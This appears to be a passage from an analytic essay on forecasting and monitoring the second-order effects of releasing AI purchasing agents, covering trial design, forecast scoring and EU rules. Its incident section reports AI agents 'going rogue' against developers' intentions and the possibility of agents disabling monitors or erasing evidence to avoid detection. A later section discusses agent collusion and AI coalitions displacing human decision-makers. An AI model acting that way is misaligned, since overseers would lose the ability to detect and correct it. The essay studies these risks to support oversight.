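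Someone other than the owner should check that the condition works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the formula condition, the board could provide oversight, the duty manager could own the risk, a data team could monitor the stock figures, and auditors from outside the launch team could trigger a practice alarm to see what happens.

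Owners also need the power to carry out the response. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share rules, or nobody has central authority. It warns that interactions can cause failures outside any single organisation's controls. To deal with retailers' fast price matching, for example, the company needs either an agreement with somebody who can act or a smaller release.

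### What a small trial can't show

In a staged release, a small share of users get the agents first, and more get them if nothing goes wrong. This catches many faults in individual agents, but it can miss effects that appear only when agents are common.

Suppose fast pricing software costs a shop 3,000 a month and protects 1.00 of monthly profit for each customer who uses a purchasing agent. If the shop has 10,000 customers, the software pays for itself once 30% of them have agents. It would protect only 100 a month in a 1% trial and 2,000 at 20%, so no shop would buy it at either level, and release stages of 1%, 5% and 20% would all look equally safe.

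The full release covers 10 million of the country's 40 million households, or 25%. The share will still exceed 30% in some towns, and a rival's launch could raise it above 30% in the rest of the country.

The trial is much more informative if the company concentrates its agents in one place. In a town of 250,000 households, 100,000 agents reach 40% of households, compared with 0.25% if they are spread across the country. Simulations can suggest which shares of households to try, and each stage has to last long enough for shops to react. A national chain might still ignore one town, so even this trial could miss the reaction that matters most.

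### When the comparison group is affected too

Interference occurs when a treatment affects people who didn't receive it. It can make an ordinary randomised trial badly misleading.

Suppose every household in a town pays 100 for its weekly shopping, and the company gives agents to a randomly chosen half. The agents buy most of the discounted stock, and shops raise other prices to compensate. Households with agents now pay 96 and the others pay 103. The trial measures a gap of 7, but the agents save their users only 4. The other 3 is a loss to households without agents, which exceeds the company's 2% limit on such losses. The average household saves 0.5.

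The company should therefore randomise whole towns and compare those with agents to those without. This takes many towns. If price changes vary between towns with a standard deviation σ of 3%, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ of 2%, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 36

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

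Varying the share of people treated in each place reveals more. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues did this in France with a programme that helped young graduates find work. They randomly set the share of eligible job seekers to assign to the programme in each of 235 local labour markets, from none to all, and then randomly chose which job seekers to assign. Those assigned were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of those who weren't. A trial that only compared people within the same labour market would have overstated the benefit.

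But towns aren't isolated from each other. If a marketplace raises its prices nationally, prices rise in the comparison towns too, so the measured difference understates the harm. The company could compare prices with those in another country, but countries differ in many other ways.

### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose the company watches 30 towns for ten weeks and sees no shortage. That is 300 market-weeks. If they are independent, the highest weekly rate p that the trial leaves open at 95% confidence satisfies

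(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

At a rate of 1% a week, one town would have a 41% chance of at least one shortage in a year, and a company operating in 40 such towns should expect one every two and a half weeks on average. To bring the upper bound on the weekly rate down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 market-weeks without a shortage.

Independence between the towns is also doubtful. If all 30 depend on the same price feed and the same wholesaler, the trial may be closer to ten independent weeks, which wouldn't rule out a rate as high as 26%. No calculation of this kind covers conditions that the trial didn't include, such as a stoppage at a formula factory.

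### Scoring the forecasts

After six months, the company can start to find out how good its forecasts were. Each one needs a recorded probability as well as its measure and date, and an outsider should decide what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between each probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

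Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

| Invented forecast for the first six months | Probability | Happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shops' sales fall by at least 5% in the first regions | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| A tenth of shops adopt fast price matching | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| The competition authority opens an investigation | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| A region runs out of formula for three days | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
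| More than 5% of households switch their agents off | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |

The errors add up to 0.88, so the score is 0.88/5 = 0.176. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. The team did better than that, but five forecasts are too few to prove much. If slightly fewer households had switched off their agents, the last error would have been 0.09 and the score 0.096.

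The company could make a better comparison by asking a few outsiders to answer the same questions after reading a one-page description of the product. If the outsiders score 0.17, the months of modelling haven't improved the probabilities, though they may have produced better safeguards.

The Brier score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who correctly says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible has an expected score of 0.0100. No realistic number of forecasts would be enough to tell the two apart. The company has to judge such forecasts by testing the mechanism instead.

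### Recording what nobody listed

The score doesn't count consequences that nobody thought of, because nobody gave them a probability. A team could do very well on its five questions and still miss everything important. The team should keep a separate log of surprises, recording for each one the date, who noticed it, who was affected, and whether any earlier exercise had come close to finding it.

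OpenAI described one source for such a log in January 2026. Reasoning models read conversations with users and look for subtle signs that something went wrong, even if the user hasn't noticed. This could help find a purchasing agent's unexpected mistakes. But those conversations don't include a shopkeeper who has lost a third of her sales, so the company needs other ways to hear from people like her, such as a reporting line for shops and regular calls to delivery firms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* reports that participants discussed the need to monitor groups of agents as well as individual ones, especially for diffuse incidents with no single point of failure.

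Comparing two separate logs gives a rough estimate of how many unexpected consequences are still unrecorded. Suppose the company's staff record 12, an outside panel records ten, and six are on both lists. The panel found half of the staff's items. If it also found half of all the consequences, its ten items imply a total of about 20. The two lists contain 16 between them, so about four are unrecorded. This estimate is probably too low, because staff and panel are likely to overlook the same things.

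### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Merton warned that a public prediction can prove false because people act on it. Release teams often want this to happen. If a team warns of a formula shortage, the company limits orders and no shortage follows, the warning may have prevented it or may have been unnecessary. People still disagree about how many of the year 2000 computer bug repairs were needed, because organisations made so many and few serious failures followed.

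The team can reduce this problem by making two forecasts before the decision, one for each option. It might give a 40% chance of a shortage without the limit and 5% with it. If the company then imposes the limit, the team should score only the 5% forecast and not count the 40% forecast as a mistake.

Near misses can still provide evidence about the 40% estimate. If the limit repeatedly blocked orders for more formula than a region's shops held, it probably prevented a shortage. If it blocked almost nothing, the warning may have been exaggerated, though the agents may also have learned not to place such orders. For milder harms, the company could leave a safeguard off in a few randomly chosen towns and compare them with the others.

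Some forecasts help bring about what they predict. If parents read headlines about a coming shortage of infant formula, they would stock up, so the company should probably tell wholesalers before the public.

### What public incident records leave out

Published incident reports let outsiders check some of a company's assumptions. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a reporting scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means that a model acts against what its developers or users want. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Forlini's Fortune report, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

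The dates are perhaps the most useful part, because most of the cases happened in May or June and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In the week of Forlini's report, it added four cases from June, three of which it hadn't known about until August or September. A release condition with a 12-hour response offers little protection if the company takes two months to notice the problem. The purchasing-agent company should plant harmless faults and time how long its staff take to find them.

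Disclosures of agent incidents mostly omit how often the behaviour occurs per run. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that one behaviour occurred 27 times, another "many" times, and another an unspecified number of times. Even the count of 27 is hard to interpret without the number of runs, since it would be 0.27% of 10,000 runs but 0.00027% of 10 million. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

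OpenAI's scheme is voluntary, and outsiders had reported some earlier incidents before the company did. Comparing companies' incident counts therefore can't show whose agents are safer. For example, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's published model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may reflect how much each company published rather than how its agents behaved.

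METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This is encouraging, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The definition of an incident is a bigger problem for second-order consequences, because these records cover agents that act against somebody's intentions. If 10 million agents each find their household the best price and 2,000 small shops close, there may be no incident to report. Writers for AI Frontiers propose "model deployment cards" that would describe how agents behave after release. These cards would be more useful here if they also covered effects on people who don't use the agents.

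### What the rules ask for

The European Union has the most detailed requirements, but they apply mainly to developers of powerful models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk.

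Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories to its safety chapter must estimate how likely and severe each systemic risk is. An overview titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a cycle in which risk modelling guides testing, and monitoring after release feeds back into the analysis. This is close to what the purchasing-agent company needs, but the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. A company that builds its agents on someone else's model would generally fall outside it, even with 10 million users.

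The risks are different too. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Small shops' lost sales don't obviously fit any of these, and competition law may be more relevant. The code does require outside evaluators, except for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similar benchmark results would only weakly support that exemption where agents interact.

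Martino Lena's main complaint is that providers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible without dictating them. Publishing release conditions before a launch would also make some of these choices visible, since outsiders could see whether the company later changed a threshold.

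There is less agreement on rules for groups of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announces the results of a 2026 workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution. It names five areas for action:

- Identify: give agents standard IDs so that people can trace who is responsible.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including for conflict and collusion.
- Monitor: watch continuously, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
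- Report: share incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward good behaviour.

Although the memo's title promises thresholds, the announcement gives no numbers. The company still has to choose its own and defend them.

### Measuring who still decides

Some consequences develop too gradually for any single threshold to detect. Households may slowly stop choosing what they buy, and retailers' staff may stop setting prices. The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to track this using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. The method examines decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. The report's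 three measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

Suppose a majority vote of five managers sets a retail chain's prices. Any three can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. If AI agents replace two managers, only one of the ten is still all human. If an agent replaces a third manager, no all-human coalition remains, and the three agents can set prices without any person's vote. The minimal coalitions still have three members each, so the change is visible only in their membership.

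Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems control which options people see. In the extreme case, a single minimal coalition decides everything. They recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as critical infrastructure, and regularly checking whether an organisation could return decisions to people.

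The measures are harder to apply outside a formal vote. A household counts as a decision-maker whether it approves every basket in two seconds or rejects half of its agent's suggestions. If the agent shows the household three detergents out of sixty, it has already made most of the choice. The company could record how often households change a basket and what happens when they see more options. Once a year, it could also ask a thousand households to shop without their agents for a week and retailers to let their staff set prices for a day.
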